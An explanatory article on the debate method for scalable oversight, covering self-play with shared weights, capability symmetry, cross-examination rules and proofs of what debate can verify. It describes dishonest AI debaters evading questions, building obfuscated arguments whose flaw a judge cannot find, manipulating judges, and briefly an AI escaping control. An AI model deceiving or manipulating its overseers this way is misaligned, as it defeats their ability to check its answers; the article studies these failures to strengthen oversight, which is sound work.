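# One model debating itself: the argument from equal capability

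## The debate game and what it means for opponents to be equal

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI debaters argue opposing points before a judge, who is usually less capable than either of them, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. If the debater arguing for the truth tends to win, training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. For this to work, the dishonest debater must not be the more skilled one. Researchers usually try to ensure this by having one neural network argue both sides. How far this makes the debaters equal depends on which of several meanings of "equal" one has in mind.

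### Judging what one cannot check

Ordinary training from human feedback needs a rater who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how hard this is. For the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate the desired behaviour. For harder ones, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance, as with a robot doing a backflip. For the hardest, a person can do neither, and an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, described the problem in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

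The field that studies this is called scalable oversight. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's starting point as a function from situations to right actions that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. The paper divides the task into training a model to compute the function and checking that a trained model does so.

A person who cannot check an AI system's answer could ask a second system to point out flaws in it, but may be unable to check the criticism either. So the two systems need to keep replying to each other until they reach something the person can judge, and debate makes this exchange a game that one of them wins.

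### The game and the hopes built on it

The simplest version of the 2018 game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning, so one gains what the other loses.

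The arguing serves training only. Once training is over, the system can give its answer at step 2 and stop.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would side with Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

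The two debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches or average temperatures. A debater who abandons that line, for example by switching to Hawaii halfway, should lose. The full case for Bali would be a tree of points and counterpoints too large to show anyone. But if both debaters choose their moves well, a single path through the tree is evidence about the whole tree, because each debater has good reason to steer towards the other's weakest point.

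In a free-choice debate like this one, each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to lie and both may defend the truth. Many experiments instead assign sides, so one debater must argue for the false answer. The contest between an honest debater and a dishonest one matters in both cases. In free-choice debate, it arises whenever a debater tries arguing for a falsehood, and training discourages the attempt only if the honest opponent wins.

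A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. If the judge sides with Alice with probability *p*, her payoff is *p* and Bob's is 1 − *p*. These payoffs add up to one rather than zero, but the constant doesn't change what either player should do. The debaters' interests are opposed to prevent them from striking a bargain. If both were instead rewarded for honest conduct, they could agree on a consistent set of lies, because the judge has no independent test of honesty.

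The solution concept for such games is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. It matters here because training that keeps improving each debater against the other can only settle where neither has an obvious improvement left.

What the debaters would do at such a point depends on the central claim of the 2018 paper, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The size of this effect is called the truth advantage, meaning how much easier it is to win with the true answer than with a false one when the debaters are equally able. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, so it may hold in some settings and fail in others. Their own experimental support was a small test with images of handwritten digits. A liar with enough extra skill could overcome the truth advantage, much as a strong chess player can give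 away a rook and still beat a beginner.

Three hopes depend on the central claim. The first is that in every equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details and counterarguments that the other missed. The second is that training can find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it, using some version of gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of a network's parameters). The third is that honesty doesn't make debaters weaker, so that at equilibrium they are about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

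These can fail separately. Even if honest play is the equilibrium, training could cycle without settling there. Both debaters could become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that the first to lie again would win. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the method, Amodei and Irving conceded that self-play had worked well in practice for Go and other games but that they had no theoretical guarantee of its performance. Lechner and colleagues later modeled debaters who do not know the judge's standards in advance and must learn them from verdicts. They construct cases in which debaters who oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a constant number of mistakes. These cases show that training may not find a winning strategy for the honest side even when one exists, though they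 do not show that debate training fails on practical questions. As for strength, playing the game well may require a more capable network than knowing the answer does, and training two debaters takes more computation than training one system to answer directly.

### One network in two roles

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, each depending on the text before it. Its behaviour is determined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its input text. Running the same network twice with different instructions produces two debaters with shared weights. *SPIRAL* (2025), a method for training language models on two-player games, uses θ₀ and θ₁ for the weights of two separate players and sets θ₀ = θ₁ = θ when the players share weights. The probability of a response *y* is then π_θ(*y* | *s*, *p*, *G*), where *s* is the state of the game *G* and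 *p* is the player's role. The debaters differ only in *p* and the text so far.

For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward.) The model plays both the proposer, who offers a solution, and the critic, who attacks it. It first receives the proposer's prompt and the problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution. It then receives the critic's prompt, the problem and the solution, but not the private reasoning behind it. It reasons in private again and writes a critique. A smaller model with fixed weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as judge, reading the exchange and voting eight times on whether the proposer wins. If six votes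 favour the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Roughly half of each training batch consists of proposer turns and half of critic turns, and both contribute to a single update of the shared weights.

It may look as if the two rewards should cancel, since the same network receives both. They do not cancel, because the update has no need to compare the proposer with the critic. SPIRAL keeps a separate running average for each role and scores every turn against the average for its own role:

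A_p = R_p − b_p

Here R_p is the reward in role *p*, b_p is the usual reward in that role, and A_p, the "advantage", sets the direction and size of the update. Suppose a proposer usually gets 0.6 and a critic 0.4. If a debate ends 0.75 to 0.25, the solution has an advantage of +0.15 and the critique −0.15. The update makes such solutions more likely under the proposer's prompt and such critiques less likely under the critic's. The network can improve in both roles, and each improvement in one gives the other a harder opponent, so the difficulty rises with the network's skill.

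A model that debates itself wins exactly half of its debates, counting both sides, however good it is, so its win rate can't measure its skill. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead measured skill through cross-play, in which different models or versions of a model debate each other. They ran tournaments between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at successive points in training. They still used self-play to measure how often the judge reached the right answer.

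The opponent need not change at every step, either. Arnesen and colleagues trained in rounds. The current checkpoint debated a copy of itself on a large batch of questions, and training on those debates then produced the next version. The network therefore learned to beat speeches from a recent, frozen copy of itself. Irving and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of opponents from different stages of training as a partial defence against the cycle of forgetting and renewed lying. All these variants count as "self-play", but "shared weights" strictly means that both debaters are the same network at the same moment. A frozen copy is a close approximation as long as the update between versions stays small.

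### The gap between the debaters and the gap to the judge

Capability symmetry is the condition that neither debater is more able than the other, or at least that the gap between them is small. Irving and colleagues state that debate relies on the debaters having approximately equal strength, because a debater who is too strong may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

Debate is needed because the debaters can do things the judge can't. A judge who could do everything they can would mark the answers directly. Irving told Quanta Magazine that the debaters have to be better than the judge in some way, but that which way is an open question. Arnesen and colleagues gave the debaters more information: both could read a short story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Kenton and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge, though at the start of training the debater solved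 slightly fewer problems than the judge, which solved about 66%, and it pulled ahead only as training went on. The debaters' advantage also has to be in the right skill. Kenton and colleagues cite a finding by Elasky and colleagues (2026) that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Widening this gap does not always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared four oversight games using Elo ratings, strength scores whose difference predicts who wins. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Equal debaters also cannot make up for a biased judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites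 a result by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors in judging could let the dishonest side win.

### Same weights, information, computing budget and role strength

The 2018 paper states that equally capable debaters are easy to get because both agents can use the same weights. Sharing weights makes their networks identical, but equal capability also depends on three other kinds of equality, none of which follows from shared weights.

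Two runs of one network have the same knowledge from training, but they may have different information in the debate. The DeepMind critic reads the finished solution before writing, while the proposer must commit to a solution without knowing what the critic will attack. Neither sees the other's private reasoning. Irving and colleagues considered changing this by giving each debater access to the other's earlier internal activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes), which they expected to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

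Two debaters running the same network can still have different computing budgets. The network does far more computation when it writes ten thousand words of private reasoning than when it writes a hundred. Limits on visible text can also differ by role. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques and rebuttals at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs but set no such cap on the proposer's solution. Theorists treat computing time as a separate quantity. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) builds games in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when it is limited to strategies that run within a fixed time.

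Role strength, finally, is how well a model performs in a given role or on a given side. The truth advantage needs this kind of equality, which is the hardest to arrange. SPIRAL keeps separate averages because roles can have different expected rewards even under a shared policy; *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which does the same, notes that such differences persist under optimal play. Arnesen and colleagues had every question in their tournament debated twice, with the sides swapped, because some positions are easier to defend. The clearest case is the early DeepMind runs without word limits, in which the critic soon won on almost every problem against a proposer with identical weights. In the blog post accompanying the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the critic's advantage to its seeing the solution first, which means that unequal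 information made the roles unequal in strength.

Irving and colleagues foresaw that speaking order could cause problems and proposed simultaneous statements, a second debate with the order reversed, or a points handicap like the one given to the second player in Go. Arnesen and colleagues adopted simultaneous statements. These measures address turn order but not any advantage that comes from the role itself, such as attacking a solution rather than defending it, or arguing for one answer rather than another.

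The prompt that assigns a language model its job may also call up a persona, which is a character with its own manner, apparent beliefs and aims that the model takes on in a given context. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate many such characters from the text they first train on, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users meet. The three are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more narrowly, as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. On either definition, two debaters with identical weights can have different characters, and those characters may not be equally good at arguing.

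## The case for one model arguing both sides

A liar with enough extra skill can overcome the advantage of arguing for the truth, and training then rewards lying. Supporters of shared weights want to prevent this by ensuring that the liar is never more skilled than its opponent.

### How a stronger liar reverses the reward

The Elo formula gives a simple way to see the reversal. A debater rated *d* points above its opponent has this chance of winning:

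P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. Suppose defending the true answer is worth 100 rating points. The honest side then wins 64% of the time if the debaters are equally able. If the liar is 200 points stronger, the honest side is a net 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. In the table, a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, and the last column compares the honest side's average reward with one half.

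| Liar's extra skill | Honest side wins | Honest side's reward minus one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 64% | +0.14 |
| 100 points | 50% | 0 |
| 200 points | 36% | −0.14 |
| 300 points | 24% | −0.26 |

Training compares each reward with the usual one. If the usual reward is one half, equally skilled debaters get a push of 0.14 towards honesty. A liar with 200 extra points of skill produces an equal push towards lying, even though the judge is no worse and the truth is still worth 100 points. More training doesn't help, because further debates push the same way on average. The push changes direction where the liar's extra skill equals the truth advantage.

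A gap of 200 points is not enormous. It means winning about 76% of debates in which neither side has the better case.

These numbers apply when the debaters are assigned sides. If the stronger debater could choose its answer, it would learn to be honest after trying both. Against the same honest opponent, it wins 64% of the time by lying but would win 76% by telling the truth, because it would keep its lead in skill and no longer have to overcome the truth advantage.

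That reassurance depends on the truth advantage staying at 100 points however weak the opponent is, which is doubtful. Lying is risky because the opponent can expose the lie, but Irving and colleagues worry about a debater so strong that its opponent can't. Such a debater can pick whichever answer the judge already finds attractive, and an attractive falsehood may do better than the truth. If the falsehood has a 100-point advantage over the truth, the stronger debater wins 85% of the time by lying and 76% by being honest. Training then pushes it towards lying, even though nobody assigned it the false side.

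The same reasoning applies to outright manipulation. Irving and colleagues consider an AI that could talk a person into something dangerous through text alone. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so limiting the length of statements would force the manipulator to spread its attempt over several turns. The other debater could then win by pointing out the manipulation, but only if it could recognise it.

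The rules of the debate affect how much extra skill a liar needs, as the small experiment with handwritten digits in the 2018 paper shows. Both debaters saw the whole image. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed one at a time. A single search procedure chose the moves for both sides, with 10,000 trial continuations per move, so neither side was more able. With six pixels revealed, the honest side won on 88.9% of images if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but on only 74.4% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The Elo formula converts these rates to truth advantages of about 360 and 185 points. With four pixels, the rates were 85.2% and 59.7%, or about 300 and 70 points.

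One way to keep the reward pointing towards honesty is to write rules that make lying harder. The digit game is unusually hard on liars because neither debater can misreport a pixel, but nobody knows how large the truth advantage is when debaters argue an open-ended question in prose. If the debaters are equally skilled, we don't need to know, because any truth advantage above zero makes the reward point towards honesty.

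### What shared weights add

Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said in effect in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that if people don't favour the truth even slightly when two evenly matched debaters argue before them, she could see little hope for overseeing such systems. She also said that the debaters should probably be two copies of the same model. Others define debate in terms of copies. Julian Michael, in his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, described it as taking copies of an AI and training them to argue for alternative answers.

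Using two copies of one model is attractive partly because it is hard to check whether two separate models are equally capable. If model A beats model B in 64% of debates, A may tell the truth more often, or it may just argue better. Researchers could tell which with an answer key, but debate is meant for training models on questions that have none. They could measure both models on questions with known answers and hope that the ratings carry over to the others, but they would have to keep measuring because both models change during training. If the debaters share weights, their networks are identical at every step, though differences between the roles can remain.

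For a very capable system, a copy may also be the only equally capable opponent available. Irving and colleagues use the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any person. If AlphaZero proposes a move, a person can't tell whether it is good. A weaker program might miss the reply that refutes it, which would make a bad move look good. But another copy of AlphaZero can play that reply, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends and a novice can count the score. Because both players are the same system, any improvement to the one being checked also improves the checker.

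In self-play, the task gets steadily harder as the players improve, which Irving and colleagues call a natural curriculum. If Alice and Bob both start with random parameters, each has only a random opponent to beat at first. OpenAI compared the training to that of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that learned Go by playing against itself.

Two separate networks could follow the same curriculum, but the curriculum breaks down if one network gets far ahead. By the Elo formula, a debater 800 points behind wins about 1% of its debates. Almost everything it tries earns a reward of zero, so it learns little about which attempts were better. The stronger debater also learns little, because it wins whether it argues well or badly. The variance of a reward that is either 1 or 0 is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of winning. This is 0.25 at even odds and only about 0.01 at a gap of 800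 points. Sharing weights prevents one side from getting ahead of the other in training, but debates can still be lopsided if one role is much easier, as in the early DeepMind runs where the critic nearly always won.

Sharing a network also means training one instead of two, and that network learns from both the attack and the defence in each debate. Irving and colleagues suggest that looking for objections is a good way to think in general. If so, a model that practises attacking answers may also get better at answering questions. If a separate network did all the attacking, this skill would not transfer directly to the network that answers.

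### Why self-play gives a win rate of one half

That a model wins half of its debates against itself follows from the symmetry of the game. Let u(σ, τ) be the probability that a debater using strategy σ beats a debater using strategy τ. A zero-sum game is symmetric if the two seats are interchangeable, which means that

u(σ, τ) = 1 − u(τ, σ)

If both debaters use σ, this becomes u(σ, σ) = 1 − u(σ, σ). So u(σ, σ) = 1/2, which means that every strategy, good or bad, wins half the time against itself.

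The value of such a game is the highest chance of winning that a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. Neither player can guarantee more than one half, because the opponent might use the same strategy. The minimax theorem, a basic result about zero-sum games, implies that the two players' guarantees add up to one when they may randomize, so each must be exactly one half.

Ordinary debate is not quite symmetric, because speaking first may help or hurt. Simultaneous statements or a second debate in reverse order would make it symmetric, though Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous statements may make the game noisier or harder to learn and that a second debate doubles the amount to read. Choosing the first speaker by coin toss also removes the effect of speaking order from the average win rate.

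In all these versions, a model debating itself wins 50% of the time, whether it is still untrained and producing nonsense, both debaters have learned to defend the truth well, or both have become skilled liars. A steady 50% win rate therefore doesn't show whether training has worked, failed or stalled.

When sides are assigned, the share of debates that the honest side wins, *h*, is more useful than the average win rate over both sides. The liar wins 1 − *h*, so that average is always one half. In the illustration above, *h* could be 64% or 36% and the average would be the same. But measuring *h* requires questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Cross-play can show that a model has become better at winning, but not whether it wins by finding better evidence or by misleading the judge more skilfully.

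Win rates for each seat can also reveal manipulation that the average hides. Irving and colleagues suggest that if an agent learned to manipulate the judge, it might start to win every time it spoke first, because its copy would have the same trick but would get its turn too late. They add that this warning sign would not help if the first successful manipulation also let the AI escape control.

### Cross-examination and what copies know about each other

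So far, the argument has needed the debaters to be equally able. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) make the stronger claim that each debater knows everything the other knows, because they are copies of each other. Their debate rules rely on this claim.

The rules came from experiments at OpenAI in 2019, in which people played the debaters. Two people who understood a tricky physics problem debated it, and one had to be honest while the other had to defend a wrong answer. The team wanted judges who did not understand the problem to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of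 their case.

Ambiguous wording was a particular problem. One question concerned an iceberg containing a large air bubble and floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. An increase for the ice and air together would, but their combined displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited each objection. The honest debater could explain the switch, but found this hard within a 250-character limit.

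Barnes and colleagues responded with a more structured debate:

1. Each debater writes a short argument made of two to four claims. Both write at the same time.
2. Each debater raises objections to the other's argument.
3. The debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the other points drop out. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
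5. The debate ends when it reaches a fixed number of rounds or when no challenged objections remain. The judge decides the last, narrow dispute, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

A debater may cross-examine its opponent instead of making an argument, by asking a question about something the opponent wrote earlier. A copy of the opponent, restored to the moment just after it wrote that passage, answers. The copy has seen nothing that came later, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the current dispute. The questioner may ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

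In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks its copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest side disputes the inference that greater displacement means spilled water. If the copy answers "ice and air", the honest side disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes. If the copy refuses to choose, the honest side can rephrase the question and then show the judge that the copy is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues only hope that exposing the evasion will be enough, and they allow that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rules.

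The iceberg example doesn't strictly require the two debaters to have the same weights. Any AI debater can be questioned about its earlier statements if someone has saved a copy of it. Barnes told Filan that this was one of the main advantages of AI debaters over human ones. Shared weights help the honest side see which word its opponent is using in two senses, but it doesn't need them to ask about that word.

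Larger arguments, however, contain too many ambiguities to ask about. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose intermediate states are too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater gives a false final result and vaguely describes the state of the computation at the start, halfway through and at the end. At least one half must contain an error, and the honest debater must choose which half to challenge. In the opening round, it can decide by asking about a single bit of the middle state. In later rounds, all three descriptions are vague and each may fit exponentially many exact states, so no manageable number of questions will locate the error.

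According to Barnes and colleagues, the honest side already knows how an early copy of the liar would answer a question about any bit of any state, so it can act as if the liar had written out every state in full. In each round, it finds a half that contains an error and challenges it. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, 100 rounds narrow the dispute to a single step involving a few bits. If the liar then describes those bits as its early copy would, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the liar changes one, the honest side asks the early copy about that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

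In the idealized theory, this extends debate from problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to problems in NEXP, which include some whose solutions take exponential time to check. If the liar has not settled on an answer, the argument assumes that the honest side knows how likely each answer is.

The team's version for human debaters shows how much depends on this knowledge. People can't restore an earlier copy of themselves, so the debaters instead went back to the relevant round whenever one gave an answer the other had not expected. The debater who gave the answer committed to it, and they replayed the debate from there. If a debate ended without such an interruption, each side had correctly predicted the other. This required the debaters to cooperate in good faith and tell each other in advance what they were thinking. Barnes and colleagues expected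 AI copies to have the same knowledge without needing to cooperate.

### Whether a copy knows what its twin has worked out

One reader disputed that expectation in a comment under the Barnes and colleagues post on the Alignment Forum, arguing that copies might sensibly use their computing time to understand their own positions and not each other's. The commenter imagined racing against a copy of themselves, each with a separate puzzle. Both can see both puzzles and even each other's thoughts, but each works only on its own puzzle and doesn't know what the other has learned.

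The comparison is not exact, because a player in the race gains nothing by studying the other puzzle, while the honest side in a debate can win by finding the flaw in its opponent's case. But the honest side has limited computing time and must also defend a true answer. The liar can put all its effort into one misleading argument and knows where it has hidden the weak point. Because their weights are identical, each debater could work out what the other has worked out, but it may not have done so.

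In a reply in the same discussion, one participant proposed that the debaters share activations as well as weights. The liar's activations would carry traces of its planning. The participant described two outputs on top of one model or, more realistically, one output consulted twice, and was quite uncertain about such details, but less so than about whether anything like debate would work at all.

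This is close to Irving and colleagues' earlier proposal that debaters share activations, so that "the two agents become one agent competing against itself". In their version, training must treat the activations a debater receives as fixed inputs. Otherwise Alice could learn to have thoughts whose purpose is to make Bob argue badly.

This reply partly answers the commenter's objection, because the honest side no longer has to repeat its opponent's reasoning to know it. The honest side still has to learn to read the activations, which takes capacity and training. The liar can also see which of its weaknesses the honest side has noticed. The reply supports sharing activations, which is a stronger condition than sharing weights, and the DeepMind runs did not meet it.

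### A game that may have no equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues had a different worry about debaters who can predict each other. Under cross-examination, a lying debater is easier to attack if its opponent can predict its answers. But its answers must also match those of its earlier copy, or the honest side will expose the inconsistency. The opponent and the earlier copy are both copies of the liar, so the liar must give answers that its earlier copy can predict but its opponent can't.

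They compare this to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which four copies of one player form two teams of two. Teammates must make the same move or their team loses, and they can't agree on a move without the other team finding out. If a team settles on rock, the other team can predict this and play paper. In the ordinary game, a player avoids this by choosing at random, but here two teammates who each choose at random make the same move only a third of the time. A team therefore does best to settle on one fixed move, whatever the other team does. But whichever moves the two teams settle on, at least one team would do better to switch, so no pair of strategies is stable. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the same is true of debate with cross-examination. If so, training could keep changing the debaters' strategies indefinitely.

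The comparison applies most clearly to liars. An honest debater has no reason to hide its answers and will give the same ones whenever asked. Barnes and colleagues want the judge's instructions to make honest play beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time. If the instructions achieve this, two honest debaters in a symmetric game would be in equilibrium, because if either one started to lie, its chance of winning would fall below one half.

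Training still has to reach that point, and most of the debaters it produces along the way will be partly dishonest. The judge is told to assume that one debater is completely honest, which may be false for much of training. Barnes and colleagues note that a judge who reliably prefers complete honesty may not reliably prefer a debater that lies less to one that lies more. A model that became slightly more honest might then get no reward for it. Another commenter on the post thought there might be some reward, since the debater whose lies are more blatant will usually be caught first. This would require judges to punish a lie even when it has little bearing on the question.

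Barnes also found a limit to mutual knowledge when she played both debaters in a problem about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she reasoned that without friction both jets must reach equally far, or else one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would reach farther. She was fairly sure that the second argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, even though each debater knew everything the other knew. It was an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

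## How much equality the proofs need

Whether equal ability is enough for the honest side to win is partly a mathematical question, and several proofs answer it for idealized versions of debate. Each proof specifies how much computation the debaters can do, so a "stronger" debater is one with more computing power. The proofs also replace the judge with a fixed procedure whose verdicts don't depend on how persuasively the debaters argue.

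### Counting primes with unlimited computing power

The 2018 paper proves that optimal play in debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. "Limited" means that the memory grows like a fixed power of the question's length, such as n², rather than like 2ⁿ. One such problem is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit. A computer could try every possible game in turn while storing only the current one, but it would never finish in practice. But the judge has to be fast, so its running time must also grow like a fixed power of the question's length.

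The proof builds up the debate one turn at a time. Write H for the judge and q for the question. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob replies with y, Alice can force a win when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, formulas of this kind can express every problem in PSPACE.

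Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15.
2. Bob knows that there are only two from 8 to 15, so he challenges that half.
3. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the claim about 12 to 15.
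4. Alice claims that 12 and 13 include one prime and that 14 and 15 include another. Bob challenges the claim about 14 and 15.
5. Alice claims that 15 is prime. The judge finds that it is not, and Bob wins.

The judge only adds small numbers and tests one of them for primality. Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but if the total is false, at least one of its two halves must be false too. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

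Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all numbers up to 1,000 bits long takes about 1,000 rounds. But Bob has to know which half of each count is wrong. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps for that range, which no real computer could complete. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power.

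The proof relies on Bob's ability to find the false half, not on the equality of the two unlimited debaters. Once Alice has given a false total, her computing power can't help her, and Bob would beat a weaker Alice in the same way. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Equal debaters and a flaw that neither can find

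Real debaters have limited computing power, so being equally capable may not be enough. After experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct obfuscated arguments, like the one about the two pipes, with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with a 100-step argument. The argument works only if every step is true, and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows from separate reasoning that the conclusion is false, but neither debater knows which step is wrong. If the judge has time to check only one step, chosen at random, they will miss the false one 99% of the time.

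The judge can't solve this by siding with whoever doubts a long argument, because an honest debater may also need 100 steps, and the liar can object that one of them must be wrong without saying which. If the judge instead accepts an argument unless the checked step fails, honest arguments always win and dishonest ones win 99% of the time. If each side presents the argument in half the debates, the honest side wins 50.5% of them, a truth advantage of about 3.5 Elo points.

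So the reward still favours honesty, but only slightly. With a million steps and one error, the judge would catch the liar in about one in a million debates, and lies would hardly ever fail during training.

It may seem odd that a liar can plant an error without knowing where it is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe using formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks some unrelated statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both of these:

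- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the error is in the assertion that A is true. If A is true, the error is in the "if" statement, because F is false. (In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false.) The liar doesn't know whether A is true, so it doesn't know which assertion is wrong. It can then defend each assertion in a similar way, using new statements that also seem 50% likely. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 assertions. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

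Sharing weights doesn't help the honest side with such an argument. Reading the liar's activations doesn't help either, because they don't contain the location of the error. Cross-examination also fails, because the liar's earlier copy can answer every question consistently without being able to identify the false step.

Another example involves RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. Both debaters can run a quick test proving that it isn't prime. The liar nevertheless claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. To know which claim to challenge, the honest debater would have to find out where the factors lie, and repeating this would amount to factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. An honest debater with enough extra computing power could find a factor and win, but a small lead wouldn't be enough.

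Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest proof. They are more worried about physics, where they believe that for every question they were studying, they could construct a false argument that is hard to tell from an honest one. Their evidence is informal, and a reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

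The same reader suggested that the honest side could start a debate about whether the liar's argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems. The expert might feel that an approach makes a problem needlessly messy but be unable to turn that feeling into steps a judge can check.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that limiting the debaters' computing power shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are problems where a correct answer has a proof short enough to write out in full and check with a fast procedure that may use random choices. So equal ability is not enough for the honest side to win on the harder problems debate was meant to solve.

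### How a weaker honest side can win

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras take the other route and require one debater to write out the whole argument. Their simplest result using cross-examination concerns a question that a known set of instructions can answer in T steps, some of which may call for a human judgement. They prove that there is a debate with these properties:

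- The honest side needs computing time of order T log T, only slightly more than answering the question takes.
- The judge needs far less time and consults human judgement a constant number of times, however large T is.
- The honest side always wins, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

Alice writes out every step. Bob checks them and names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For example, if Alice writes a bill with a million lines and a false total, at least one line must contain an error, however clever she is. Bob can find it by going through the bill with a calculator. If the bill is correct, a dishonest Bob can challenge any line, but the judge will find that it is right.

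Here, unlike in an obfuscated argument, Bob can check every step himself. He needs enough computing power to go through the entire argument, but not as much as Alice, so this kind of debate doesn't require them to be equal.

The result depends on several other conditions. Both debaters must be able to predict how a person would judge each step. The judge must be able to question separate copies of the debaters, and human judgement must be reliable on the one step that the judge checks. This last condition rules out manipulation by assumption. The theorem shows that extra computing power can't make a false line true, but it leaves open whether a very persuasive system could make a person misjudge that line.

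People also disagree with each other, so one version of the theorem treats human verdicts as random. The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning in college students. Alice excludes a study and predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges the prediction, the judge asks raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

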